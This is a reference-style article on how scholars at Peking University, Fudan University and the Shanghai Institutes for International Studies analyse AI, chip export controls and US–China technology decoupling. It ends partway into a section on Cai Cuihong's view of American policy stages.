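# AI and US–China Relations: Research at Peking University, Fudan University and Shanghai Think Tanks

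## The institutions, their scholars and the dispute they study

China and the United States build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats the other's progress as a security matter. Since 2019, Washington has used trade rules to limit the technology that Chinese firms can buy, especially the chips that run AI. Beijing has responded by funding domestic suppliers and imposing its own export limits. The two governments have also occasionally discussed the dangers of AI. Chinese specialists in international relations write about these issues for officials, for one another and, in English, for foreigners. Much of this work comes from Peking University in Beijing, Fudan University in Shanghai, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign-policy think tank funded by the city of Shanghai.

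Four claims recur in this research: that China depends on foreign technology, that American policy amounts to containment, that two separate AI systems are forming, and that the two countries could still reach limited agreements on AI risk. Scholars give these claims very different weight.

All of these scholars work in state institutions, and several write unpublished reports for the government. Their published work is not official policy, but it isn't independent of politics either. In 2022 the Peking University institute withdrew a report on technology competition within days of releasing it.

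### Peking University

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS), part of Peking University's School of International Studies, began as a smaller centre in May 2007 and took its present form in October 2013. The institute's *About IISS* lists clients including the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the Foreign Ministry and the Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties. IISS also advises two military bodies, the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Science. It does much of its work through projects for the National Social Science Fund and the Ministry of Education, and government departments, companies and public institutions commission further reports.

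For outside readers, the institute publishes occasional policy briefs, a yearly review of China's strategy in Chinese and English, and an English-language journal, *China International Strategy Review*. The journal publishes authors from several countries, and its *Overview* attributes the views in the journal to the individual authors. The institute also holds seminars in the North Pavilion, a campus building that gave its name to a series of dialogues and a series of salons. There have been at least eleven rounds of the dialogues.

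In July 2023 the institute brought 12 American scholars to Beijing for a North Pavilion meeting with 17 Chinese scholars. Most of them had not met in person for more than three years. Its partner on the project was the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The president's message in the institute's annual report for that year (IISS, PKU, *年报*) presents the project as an answer to the Party leadership's call for more exchange between Chinese and American citizens. In the resulting volume, *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, Kennedy (2024) thanks the China-United States Exchange Foundation, based in Hong Kong, for paying for the Chinese side's participation. The Henry Luce Foundation supported the project as a whole. Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Yu Tiejun recall in their introduction that opinions differed as much within each national group as between the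 two. Lei Shaohua and Qi Haotian of Peking University each contributed a chapter on AI governance.

Wang Jisi, the institute's best-known scholar, founded it and was its president from 2013 to 2022. He is now an emeritus professor, according to IISS, PKU's *WANG Jisi* (2025). He had earlier run the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and he sat on the Foreign Ministry's advisory committee from 2008 to 2016, according to World Policy Conference's *Jisi Wang*. Yu Tiejun, a specialist in international security, now leads the institute. Caixin's *Yu Tiejun* (2024) also lists him as executive editor-in-chief of the journal. Qi Haotian, who writes on AI governance, is an associate professor at the school and a senior research fellow at the institute.

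### Fudan University

Fudan has two relevant groups, an older one that studies foreign countries and a new one for AI governance. The older is the Institute of International Studies (IIS Fudan), which the university formed in November 2000 from several existing centres, including the Center for American Studies. In December 2025 IIS Fudan reported having 14 centres and 33 full-time researchers and teachers, 16 of them full professors. The institute says they publish an average of 10 books and 100 academic papers a year. The Ministry of Education has designated the Center for American Studies a "key research center", and Fudan has its own American studies journal, *Fudan American Review*.

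The institute has a formal link to the Foreign Ministry, which named it a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" for 2025–2027 at a ceremony on 20 August 2025. IIS Fudan (2025) describes this as its fifth consecutive term since 2013. The plainer Chinese title, 外交部政策研究课题重点合作单位, means a key partner unit for the ministry's policy-research projects. In practice, the ministry assigns topics and the institute researches them. IIS Fudan (2022), announcing the previous term, mentioned policy consultation and research on "hotspots", meaning current crises. The 2025 announcement lists policy research, advice on decisions and "diplomatic fieldwork". The designation brings the institute commissions and a regular audience among diplomats, but the institute is not a branch of the ministry, and its professors' signed articles remain their own work.

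The newer group is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), or the Fudan AI centre. Fudan launched it with support from the Shanghai municipal government on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held annually in Shanghai. Its secretariat is in the Fudan Development Institute, a think tank within the university. Fudan's president, Jin Li, heads the centre and a vice president, Chen Zhimin, is executive director, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). The centre emphasises training, policy dialogue and work with developing countries, drawing on Chinese experience of AI governance. It organises forums, publishes reports and posts summaries of speakers' remarks at its events. Because the university president leads it and the city backs it, the centre is closer to a diplomatic platform than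 to an ordinary research centre, which is useful context for reading its publications.

Wu Xinbo is dean of the Institute of International Studies and, as of April 2025, also director of the Center for American Studies, according to IIS Fudan's *Wu Xinbo and Rick Waters Discuss General Trend and Short Cycles* (2025). Cai Cuihong, a professor at the same centre, is the Fudan author who has written most about technology. She took two degrees in biophysics before her doctorate in international relations. IIS Fudan's *CAI Cuihong* (2022), a staff page with entries up to 2026, lists work from cyber strategy in the early 2000s to a 2026 book on data governance and US–China competition. She is also deputy director of the Fudan AI centre, according to the biographical note to Terry Wu's interview *AI and New Geopolitics* (2026).

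Two younger institutions-within-the-institution men (the Development Institute is their base) complete the AI side.

Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at the Development Institute, deputy director of its Center for BRICS Studies and a research fellow at the Fudan AI centre. He specialises in emerging technology and international security, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tianjiao Jiang*. He led the research for a July 2026 report from the AI centre and the Development Institute on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. Yao Xu is the AI centre's secretary-general and an associate research fellow at the Development Institute. CGAIG's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026) summarises Yao's article for Xinhua, the state news agency, explaining the chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai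 conference.

Zhao Minghao is a professor at Fudan and deputy director of its Center for American Studies, and he is also a senior research fellow of the Peking University institute. IISS, PKU's *ZHAO Minghao* is listed under resident fellows, but IIS Fudan's *ZHAO Minghao* (2014, with later updates) describes the Beijing post as non-resident, which is more plausible because his professorship is in Shanghai. Before 2019 he worked at the think tank of the Party's International Department. The Foreign Ministry, the state planning commission and the Academy of Military Sciences have all commissioned research from him, and he has joined a Chinese delegation to a China–US dialogue on AI. He is also a supervisor of the China-United States Exchange Foundation, which helped to pay for the 2023 meetings. Given these affiliations, an article by Zhao can't be taken as the view of either university.

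### The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies

SIIS, founded in 1960, is one of China's oldest government think tanks on foreign affairs, and its first president was a vice mayor of Shanghai. Unlike the two university institutes, it publishes a budget. *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026), its budget in the city's accounts, classes SIIS as a fully state-funded public institution whose job includes advising the central government and Shanghai. SIIS expected income of 64.46 million yuan (about $9 million) in 2026, including 56.07 million (87 per cent) from public funds. The budget sets aside 3.13 million yuan for academic exchange, partly to improve the image of China and Shanghai abroad through "academic diplomacy". The expected results include internal reports as well as papers and books.

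The Foreign Ministry has accredited SIIS as a policy adviser, according to the think tank's *Introduction*, and SIIS runs a joint centre on cyberspace governance with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that directs internet policy. The centre, founded in 2018, also works on AI security and governance. SIIS publishes two journals: *Global Review* (国际展望), in Chinese every two months, and the English-language *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies*.

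Chen Dongxiao leads SIIS, according to a 2023 listing in On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes. Feng Shuai is deputy director of SIIS's Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies and secretary-general of the cyberspace centre. SIIS's *Feng Shuai* describes his background in Russian and Eurasian affairs as well as AI. Lu Chuanying, who has a first degree in computer science, preceded him as secretary-general. Lu has since moved to Tongji University, also in Shanghai, where he was vice dean of the School of Political Science and International Relations in May 2026, and his recent writings no longer carry the SIIS name.

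### What the scholars publish

These scholars' views reach the public through journal articles, policy briefs, think-tank reports, interviews, newspaper columns and conference remarks. Journal articles give them room to argue and cite evidence, but conference remarks often survive only in the host's summary. *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu, 2026), the Fudan AI centre's summary of Lu's remarks to the Shanghai Forum in 2026, is good evidence of his position, but it is only one paragraph long and so is poor evidence of his reasons.

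Seminar notes are even weaker sources. On 16 January 2026, the Peking University institute and Carnegie China, part of an American think tank, held a one-day seminar on US–China competition in three regions, with a session on whether the Middle East had become a new front in the technology contest. Wang Jisi, Yu Tiejun and Qi Haotian all attended. *IISS, PKU and Carnegie China Co-Host Seminar* (Cui, 2026) lists the participants and topics but does not attribute opinions to anyone. Even when unsigned notes report an argument, readers cannot tell which participant made it.

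The scholars also write private reports for officials. Zhao's have reached members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, according to his Fudan profile. Outsiders can't tell whether the private reports are blunter or more cautious than the published ones.

### Chips, export controls and the Entity List

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's answers improve, and nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. To train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, a company links tens of thousands of AI chips or more and runs them for weeks or months. The trained model then runs on the same kinds of chip to answer users' requests.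 A developer who cannot get the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, but this uses more electricity and loses time moving data between them.

Very few companies can produce the best chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. All three steps rely to some degree on American technology, which gives the US government power over foreign companies. In the interview with Terry Wu, Cai called this "weaponized interdependence", a scholarly term for the way control of a supply-chain chokepoint can be used as political leverage.

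Export controls are the legal form of that leverage. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted country, and officials consider the item, its recipient and its intended use. Some items carry a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse the licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. The controls also cover some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if American technology or equipment was used to make it. China has export controls too, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

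The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. It targets named organisations instead of particular products, and for many of them the licence requirement covers ordinary goods as well as sensitive ones. A committee of several US departments decides who goes on it. Listing cuts off supplies to an organisation but does not freeze its assets or forbid it to sell to Americans. A supplier unsure of the rules may stop dealing with the organisation altogether.

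The scholars respond mainly to these American measures:

- May 2019: the Commerce Department puts Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List. In 2020 it extends the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology.
- October 2022: new rules restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them, and limit the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese chip plants. The Biden administration calls its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. A year later it tightens the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall under the limits.
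- December 2024: the department adds 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them in the Chinese chip industry, and restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- July 2025: the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for the export of complete American AI systems to allies.
- January 2026: the department replaces the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, with case-by-case review of sales to China. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow such sales in return for a 25 per cent share for the government.

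Policy has changed direction more than once, so an argument written before a change may not fit what came after it. Zhao published an article on American "integrated suppression" (统合性压制) of Chinese technology in 2021, when Huawei was the central case and before the AI chip rules existed. Cai's 2025 article on the "weaponization of semiconductors" came after three rounds of those rules.

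## The view that China would lose more from a technology split

On 30 January 2022, the Peking University institute published a short report comparing Chinese and American technology. Wang Jisi, then the institute's president, oversaw the work. His team concluded that a split between the two technology sectors would hurt both countries, but that "China's losses may be greater at present". The translation comes from *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses* (Normile, 2022), a news article in *Science*.

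Chinese scholars had already written a good deal about decoupling, the cutting of trade, investment, research and talent ties between the two countries' technology sectors. Hoyle (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed articles in mainland journals and found a strong consensus that Washington had started it to contain China. Some of the scholars expected it to make China more self-reliant. Wang's team also saw the United States as the driving force, but concluded that China would lose more.

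### Three fields, five angles

The report was eight pages long, or 7,600 Chinese characters according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. It was an abridged version of an interim report from a larger study. Normile credits a doctoral student and two research assistants as contributors, while Asia Times counted five researchers and doctoral students besides Wang.

Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies had been working on the subject for at least a year. Its annual report, *回顾2021·展望2022* (2021), lists a university-backed project on technology competition between great powers, which produced five sub-reports and a general report. The institute also held a seminar on AI and US–China technology competition in July 2021, and that autumn Wang and several colleagues visited Huawei's research centre in Beijing to discuss 5G and AI. The January text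 may well have come out of that project, though the annual report does not connect them.

The team chose information technology, AI and aerospace, which matter to both the economy and national security. In each field it compared the two countries on technical strength, security, talent, technical standards and the progress of decoupling. Its indicators included citations, patents, research spending and the movement of researchers. Normile noted that the text lacked supporting data, so outsiders could not check the team's judgements. A year later Wang published an English article with the same structure, *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023), which covers each field in more detail than the press reports did.

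Wang describes China's information technology industry as making nearly everything but depending on foreign suppliers at the high end. Chinese firms cover every category of integrated circuit, but they rely on foreign suppliers for basics such as the machines that print circuit patterns. Wang thought breakthroughs might be unrealistic in the near term. China had a head start in 5G, the newest mobile network technology, but its companies could still lose their suppliers because they bought high-end radio parts and photonic chips, which handle signals as light, from abroad.

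The team studied aerospace, where the split had largely happened. An American law, the Wolf amendment, has largely barred NASA from working directly with China since 2011. Wang expects China to become more or less independent in space and military aviation, where the state is the main customer. In civil aviation, which is driven by the market, China still buys whole aircraft or core parts from the West.

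### The findings on AI

China's position looked stronger in AI than in most fields. The 2022 team found China far behind in highly cited papers and originality across science as a whole. In AI, according to Wang, the two countries were closely matched in papers and citations, although the United States had a clear advantage in original research.

The American lead was clearest in hardware. The US had invented core technologies such as AI chips, and it had more computing power and better algorithms. But Wang also writes that the gaps in software, models and algorithms were limited, all less than a generation. He attributes this to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Americans invented more, but Chinese developers could download much of their software, which they could not do with chips.

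China led in uses that rely on very large datasets, such as face and speech recognition or medical image analysis. The United States led in applying machine learning to drug development, weapons and intelligence work. Wang criticises both governments on technical standards. He writes that Washington wanted an alliance of democracies to restrict the spread of Chinese AI, while Chinese agencies coordinated poorly and took different positions in different international forums.

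The report's most quoted figures were about Chinese AI students moving to the United States. Asia Times reported that 88 per cent of Chinese students who had studied AI in the US stayed there and only 10 per cent returned, and that 34 per cent of China's top AI students had remained in China while 56 per cent had moved to the US. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* also gave the 88 and 10 per cent figures as shares of all Chinese who had gone to America to study AI.

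All four figures match those in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a study by MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. In that study, they describe a much smaller group. MacroPolo looked at researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It recorded where each had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. The 88 per cent are authors who took a first degree in China, finished graduate study in the United States and then stayed to work. MacroPolo placed its sample in roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

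So the figures do not describe Chinese AI students in general. They also do not give a return rate for any one year, because the sample mixes recent graduates with experienced researchers. The narrower group arguably suited the team's purposes, since its members are the most likely to produce new methods. But the data were more than two years old when the report came out.

### Precision decoupling and precision coupling

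The team wrote in the report that the Biden administration had not yet decided how far to separate the two countries' technology sectors, but that a consensus had formed on chip manufacturing and AI. In *Tech war*, Lo quotes the team as expecting only industries "that are low-tech or have low added value" to remain linked. Wang named the two parts of this policy in the 2023 article.

"Precision decoupling" means that the United States, working with its allies, controls the core technologies that China badly needs and cannot yet make. "Precision coupling" means that Washington relaxes its controls on low-value goods and on industries where the two countries are already level. Wang doesn't give a motive for relaxing these controls, but a likely one is that banning the sale of something China already makes would cost American firms money and gain Washington very little.

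China responds by developing its own versions of what it can no longer buy. As these improve, Chinese firms have less reason to return to American suppliers even if the controls loosen, so both countries are now separating from each other. Wang calls this "two-way decoupling" and says the trend appears unstoppable.

Some of the losses the team had in mind were already visible. StratNews Global's summary of the report mentioned sanctioned companies and students whom the United States had barred. Wang adds that Chinese organisations not under sanctions had also had trouble doing ordinary business abroad. In such a split, China suffers first because it loses things it cannot replace. The United States loses sales and later, if the Chinese substitutes work, much of its leverage. The balance could therefore shift over time, and the team allowed for that by saying that China's losses "may" be greater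 "at present". The headline on Lo's article omitted both qualifications.

According to the South China Morning Post, the team thought China could become self-sufficient in some core technologies but was far from surpassing the United States across the board. Asia Times reported that the team advised China to keep up international academic exchange and technical cooperation, spend more on research and retain talented people. It did not recommend closing China off in response to American controls.

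### The withdrawal

The report was published online on Sunday, 30 January 2022, and foreign outlets were covering it by Tuesday. *Beijing risks losing tech war with Washington* (Li, 2022), published by the news agency AsiaNews, led with the danger of a Chinese defeat. According to Asia Times, the report was removed from the institute's website on Thursday, after two days of coverage in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States. On Friday, the opening day of the Beijing Winter Olympics, the South China Morning Post found that the link on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, led to a notice saying the author had deleted the post.

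Normile's "less than 1 week" fits this sequence. The China Project wrote that the paper came down after less than a day, but the day-by-day account in Asia Times is more convincing.

No official explanation is known. Neither Wang nor the institute answered Normile's emails, and the South China Morning Post got no immediate reply either. The WeChat notice suggests that the institute's account removed the post, but the institute could have been acting on instructions from higher authorities.

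Outsiders could only guess at the cause. Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy at Duke University, told Normile that the reasons were probably political, because a Peking University report should not be admitting that China is vulnerable. The China Project suspected that the problem was the report's question of whether China could find its own technological path without the United States as a guide, which cast doubt on national plans. Asia Times pointed to the timing, since Washington was reviewing China's compliance with the 2020 trade deal. It also reported commentators' view that academic work on technology doesn't usually need approval from the Party's Publicity Department. If so, the institute could have published the report without anyone senior having read it.

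### The English article of 2023

Most of the content reappeared within a year in "The Coming Technology Picture", which Wang published under his own name on China-US Focus, an English-language commentary site. A Peking University website carried the article in January 2023, so it seems unlikely that the assessment of Chinese weakness was unacceptable in itself.

Wang's 2023 version covers the same three fields and reaches the same overall verdict as the team did in 2022. The team judged that China followed the United States in most fields, was level with it in a few and led in very few. Wang writes that China leads in "an extremely small number of areas". His assessment of chip-making equipment, operating systems and the pull of American universities is no more favourable to China.

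The comparison of losses is missing, however. Wang writes that two-way decoupling will affect the relative strength of the two countries, but he doesn't say which will lose more. The percentages on returning researchers and the advice to Beijing are also missing. A reader could still infer the 2022 conclusion from the premises. The sentence stating it may have been the sensitive one, or an English text for foreigners may have attracted less attention in China.

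Oddly, the article also does not mention the American chip rules of October 2022, the clearest case of precision decoupling up to that point. It reads more like an edited version of the earlier study than an update.

### From lagging behind to losing more

Reviewers outside China mostly thought the report was about right. Brad Farnsworth, a consultant on international higher education, told Normile that experts might dispute some of the narrower findings but that the overall assessment seemed sound. The China Project called the account of China's vulnerabilities very accurate but also said it might overstate them. It placed the truth between the view of Wang's team and that of the many American commentators who had exaggerated China's strength.

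Its main complaint was that the team, in treating innovation as a national system of government, industry and universities, neglected global supply chains and said too little about markets, courts, intellectual property protection and trust between firms. The China Project found the same fault in Western studies, which tend to give Chinese government plans and subsidies too much credit.

Leaving out supply chains is the more serious omission, because the team's conclusion depends on them. A ranking of who is ahead in each field isn't enough to determine who would lose more from a split. That depends on what each country buys from the other, how quickly it can find or build a substitute, and how much its firms earn from the trade. Wang briefly mentions that the United States also relies on foreign companies to manufacture its chips, but he doesn't use this to estimate American losses.

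Later economic research partly supports this view. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how much the two countries' innovation systems depend on each other and what happens to firms when the systems separate. Chinese firms patented more but earned less, which the economists call "reinventing the wheel", meaning that the firms spent money developing things that already existed. American firms showed no comparable effect. These findings are close to what Wang's team claimed, although they concern technology in general and not AI alone.

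Han and colleagues also found that sanctioned Chinese firms and their customers suffered, but the sanctioned firms' suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. That matches the stage of Wang's forecast in which China builds its own technology. His description of decoupling as unstoppable is less well supported, since the same research shows that the two countries' innovation systems have grown steadily more integrated since 2000.

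### The 2025 seminar and the judgements that have aged

The institute returned to the subject on 23 September 2025 with a seminar on technology competition under the second Trump administration. Qin (2025), in *IISS, PKU, Holds Seminar on "Trump 2.0 and New Trends*, lists participants from SIIS, the Central Party School, an aviation industry research centre and several other organisations. Yu Tiejun, Wang's successor, spoke. One session covered American policy and its effect on technical cooperation with Europe and Japan, and the other covered the state of particular technologies.

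The participants discussed AI, aerospace and semiconductors, as the 2022 team had, and added biomanufacturing and critical minerals. By then China was using its own export controls on rare earths, so the minerals gave it leverage that the 2022 comparison had not covered. According to Qin, the participants thought that both countries had strengths and weaknesses and that technological breakthroughs had therefore become the decisive factor. The published summary does not rank the two countries or compare their losses. Its tone is more confident than in 2022, though a seminar notice can't show that the institute's scholars have changed their minds.

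The evidence on AI has changed since the seminar notice, and only half of the 2022 account of talent still holds. Chinese researchers who settled in the United States have mostly stayed, despite visa delays and espionage investigations. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses the MacroPolo data to trace the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

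The change has come among people who never leave China. In 2019 Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the leading researchers in the sample and American institutions 59 per cent. When MacroPolo repeated the exercise with papers from the 2022 conference, the Chinese share had risen to 28 per cent and the American share had fallen to 42 per cent. Wang's remark that China was not a popular place for AI researchers to work was therefore already becoming outdated when he published it.

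The American advantage in original research also looks less clear than it did. Sheehan and Zhuang write that Chinese companies and universities have rapidly caught up in pathbreaking research and in training frontier models. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, also find the two countries converging in the scale and direction of their AI patents. But Chinese patents still draw heavily on frontier American technology, while American patents draw much less on Chinese work.

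The list of Chinese strengths is outdated for a different reason. It made sense to compare face and speech recognition in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Competition has since moved to general-purpose models, which Wang's 2023 article doesn't mention. The best Chinese models are now only months behind the American leaders.

Wang described Chinese developers keeping up with the help of open-source software, but some of the borrowing now goes the other way. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and the Kimi series from Moonshot AI, whose founder, Yang Zhilin, is one of the ten who went back. The start-ups cite performance and cost. This doesn't fit the forecast that only low-value industries would stay linked, and neither does Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's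 H200 chip case by case. But the link may not last. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) mentions reports that the Trump administration has considered banning Chinese models.

The 2022 assessment has held up best on chips. Sheehan and Zhuang still think the United States has a major edge in access to the most advanced chips for both training and running AI systems.

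## The view that US technology policy is containment

Wang Jisi's team at Peking University asked what each country would lose from a technology split. Scholars of American policy at Fudan have mostly asked what the US government hopes to gain from one. The Fudan scholars usually answer that it seeks containment (遏制), which means holding back a rival's growth in general, well beyond denying it particular weapons or the parts to make them. American officials usually defend US technology controls on grounds of national security and military use, so the disagreement is as much about the purpose of the controls as about the controls themselves.

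### Closing the top, emptying the bottom

The most systematic version of the Fudan case is *The Biden Administration's Techno-Geopolitical Competition with China* (2023), published in SIIS's journal *Global Review* by Qin Yubin, then a doctoral student, and Jiang Tianjiao. They start from classical geopolitics, which explains the power of states by territory, resources and position. They add technology as a main source of power because it raises output, changes how armies fight and opens new areas to contest, such as cyberspace. Some Chinese scholars had gone further and argued that knowledge now matters more than location. Qin and Jiang keep geography in the theory because production still depends on natural resources, infrastructure and skilled workers, which vary widely between countries.

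A government that thinks this way treats a rival's technical progress as a loss of its own power. It will respond to the progress, whatever the rival does with it. Qin and Jiang believe that the Biden administration thought this way. China was strong in assembly, in processing raw materials and in basic research, and was climbing towards more valuable work. Washington tried to block the climb while moving China's basic manufacturing to other countries. They sort the American measures into four levels:

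- **Domestic:** Washington subsidises its own industry. The CHIPS and Science Act offers more than $52 billion to bring chip production back to the United States.
- **Bilateral:** it uses export controls and sanctions against Chinese companies. By March 2023 the Entity List included 639 of them, more than 155 of which the Biden administration had added.
- **Regional:** it works with Japan and South Korea on advanced chips, and encourages India and Southeast Asian countries to take over cheaper production from China.
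- **International:** it coordinates technical standards, export controls and investment screening with Europe and other allies.

Qin and Jiang doubted that the regional and international parts would work. China had been South Korea's largest export market for about a decade, and the South Korean government resented an American law that denied subsidies to electric cars built abroad. India left the trade part of the new US economic framework for the region after its first ministerial meeting. On visits to China, the German and French leaders spoke against decoupling. China's neighbours also lacked the infrastructure and skilled workers to replace it as a manufacturer, and the factories that had moved to Southeast Asia were pushing up wages and land prices there.

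The argument about allies has proved only partly right. Trade with China made many governments unwilling to decouple in general, but Washington needed only a few of them to help restrict chips. Within months of the argument's publication, Japan and the Netherlands were both restricting exports of chip-making equipment, which China could not replace.

Qin and Jiang advise China to adopt what they call "new techno-nationalism", in which the state leads research and industrial upgrading while following international rules and keeping the economy open. They want Beijing to extend the model of its national chip investment fund to other fields, without concentrating money in too few institutions. They also recommend making it easier for foreign high-tech companies to enter the Chinese market, and using the disagreements between Europe and the United States to widen China's cooperation with Europe.

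Qin and Jiang propose, unusually for this literature, that the two governments agree to let each other take moderate protective measures, such as excluding foreign companies on national-security grounds, as long as they do so openly. They evidently accept that some security restrictions are legitimate, but they object to the scale and purpose of the American ones.

### Four strategies borrowed from war

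Two years later, Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye, who was then a master's student at Fudan, described American policy in much harsher terms in *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China* (2025). They argue that technology competition has become "war-like" (战争化) and explain this with power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. The dominant state may strike first, while it is still ahead. Cai and Wang Biye think Washington is doing this with technology because it fears losing its position.

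As evidence that the gap is closing, they cite the growth of China's economy from 40 per cent of the size of America's in 2010 to 64 per cent in 2023. But measured in dollars, China's economy had reached about three-quarters of the size of America's in 2021 before falling back, so Washington introduced its toughest chip controls while the economic gap was widening. Their patent figures fit the theory better. Chinese applications rose from 391,000 in 2010 to almost 1.7 million in 2023, while American ones rose from 490,000 to 598,000, though the number of applications is a poor measure of their quality.

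Cai and Wang Biye then take six strategies from the theory of war, drawing on Robert Pape's work on bombing and Thomas Schelling's on coercion. They apply four of them to American policy and set aside decapitation (attacking the enemy's leaders) and intimidation, which they consider rare in technology competition.

| Strategy | In war | In technology competition | American measure |
|---|---|---|---|
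| Attrition | Wear down the enemy's resources | Limit China's access to capital, education and research partners | Restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI |
| Denial | Weaken the enemy's ability to fight | Withhold core technologies | Withdrawal in 2024 of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell chips to Huawei |
| Punishment | Inflict pain until the enemy loses the will to fight | Close markets to Chinese technology | Rejection of China Mobile's application to operate in the US, after eight years |
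| Risk | Threaten an escalation that nobody can control | Bring other technology powers into the campaign | The "Chip 4" grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |

The Huawei case is probably their best example. Washington withdrew the licences, citing national security, after Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel chip designed for AI tasks. The laptop was a consumer product with little apparent military value.

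Cai and Wang Biye also try to measure the damage. Huawei's revenue in the Americas fell from 52.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.4 billion in 2023, and the foreign share of its sales fell from 41 to 33 per cent. Some of their other numbers are unreliable, such as the 4.4 million researchers they report the United States gained from abroad in 2018, a figure larger than its entire research workforce.

The war analogy works well for attrition and denial, which weaken an opponent whether or not it gives in. It works less well for punishment and risk, because a state normally uses them to win a concession, and Cai and Wang Biye don't name one that would persuade Washington to lift the measures. This weakness arguably helps the containment argument. If China could not end the restrictions by changing its behaviour, they are more likely to be aimed at its growth.

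*Leading the tech revolution* (Cai and Wang, 2025), a shorter English version published in China Daily, forecast that the new Trump administration would tighten export controls and recruit foreign talent aggressively. The forecast about controls has a mixed record, since Washington loosened its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026. The one about talent looks worse, as by August 2026 Cai was listing uncertainty over American visas among the weaknesses of the US AI industry.

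Cai and Wang Biye's advice to Beijing is close to Qin and Jiang's. They say China should develop its own core technologies, protect them better and look for fields where it has an advantage, while staying open and guarding against a complete decoupling. Cai gave more detail in *Damage control* (Cai, 2025), an earlier column written with a doctoral student, Zhang Ruoyang. Cai and Zhang recommend supporting the whole chip industry from design to packaging, bringing Chinese standards closer to international ones, and working more with developing countries so that American restrictions cannot isolate China. They also want China to be more open about its technology policies so that foreigners will trust its products.

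Self-reliance is harder to combine with openness than this advice suggests. Qin and Jiang count American companies with business in China among the main obstacles to a tougher US policy. As China replaces those companies' products, they have less reason to lobby on its behalf.

### Alliances, companies and third countries

Zhao Minghao (2024), in *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens*, puts more weight on companies and alliances. He calls his approach "geotechnology" and gives it three parts. First, technology increasingly decides how strong countries are, so governments treat it as a matter of national security. Second, large technology companies have become actors in international politics, as SpaceX did when its Starlink satellites affected the fighting in Ukraine. Third, governments are building alliances around technology that tie it to supply chains, military security and ideology.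 He notes that AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and the Quad, which links the US with Japan, India and Australia, have both taken on technology work.

Zhao's most important evidence is a statement by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. According to Zhao, Sullivan said that staying ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to widen the gap with its competitors as much as possible. Zhao concludes that Washington will put more obstacles in the way of Chinese research and may try to reverse some of China's progress. He advises China to prepare for more pressure and keep its own development sustainable.

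Sullivan's remark is stronger evidence for the containment argument than any single measure Cai and Wang Biye list. A chip ban can have several motives, but Sullivan, a senior official, gave the size of the gap as the goal.

Wu Xinbo sees technology as one part of a wider rivalry. In May 2025, soon after the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days, Wu told a Fudan seminar that the first phase of the rivalry, which had been mostly about trade, was over. According to China Focus' *Fudan Scholars*, he expected the next phase to cover semiconductors, China's services sector and the exchange rate of its currency. He thought that as tariffs became less effective, Washington might turn to diplomatic pressure, its alliances and Taiwan.

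Wu also expected both governments to compete for support in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Europe and the Middle East. China had just hosted a summit with Latin American and Caribbean states, and Trump had toured three Middle Eastern countries. China is more active in this account than in Cai and Wang Biye's, where it mostly responds to American pressure. Wu criticised Beijing for not using rare earths or access to its market as leverage in the first trade war.

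### Three stages and a divided Washington

In an August 2026 interview with the news site Guancha, Cai divided American policy since Trump's first term into three stages.

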